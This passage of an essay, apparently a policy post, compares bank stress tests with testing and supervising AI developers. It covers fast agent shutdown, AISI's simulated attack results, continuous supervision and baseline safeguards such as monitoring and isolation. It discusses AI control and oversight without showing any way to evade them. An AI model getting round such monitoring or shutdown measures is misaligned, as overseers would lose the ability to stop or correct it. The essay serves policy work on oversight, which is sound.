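Opponents can point out that bank supervisors missed rising interest rates in 2022 even though rates had risen many times before. AI supervisors would have to imagine events that have never happened. A partial reply is that the same safeguards can work against many scenarios. A developer that can quickly stop any agent is better protected whatever the agent was trying to do. This resembles the Federal Reserve's argument that capital covers losses from any cause. It has a similar weakness, because fast shutdown wouldn't stop someone from using a model's answers to build a weapon.

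Models also change much faster than a bank's loans. About a month after AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts at its simulated attack, it reported 6 in 10 for a newer version of the same model. With only 10 attempts each, two equally capable versions would show a gap that large about one time in four. But the newer version also completed another simulation that no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely. An annual test could be out of date within weeks.

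The supervisor could instead require a new test whenever a developer makes a model substantially more capable or gives it more access. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, another LessWrong post, draws on financial regulation to argue for permanent supervision. That would help supervisors notice changes between tests, but it would also bring them close to the companies they watch, and the post treats regulatory capture as a particular problem with this approach.

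The most serious objection is that a pass could make people less careful. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their test until the government took them over, and those results helped justify holding very little capital. A weak AI test could do similar damage if governments treated a pass as proof of safety, or if developers used it to justify giving agents more freedom.

The supervisor can reduce this danger by letting test results add restrictions but never remove basic safeguards. A developer that passed would still need monitoring, isolated computers for risky work and staff with the power to stop a run. The American bank test has a similar rule, under which a bank's buffer cannot fall below 2.5% however well the bank does. For AI developers, the basic safeguards should probably be much stronger relative to what the test can add, because the test is less reliable and some of the possible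 harm is permanent.
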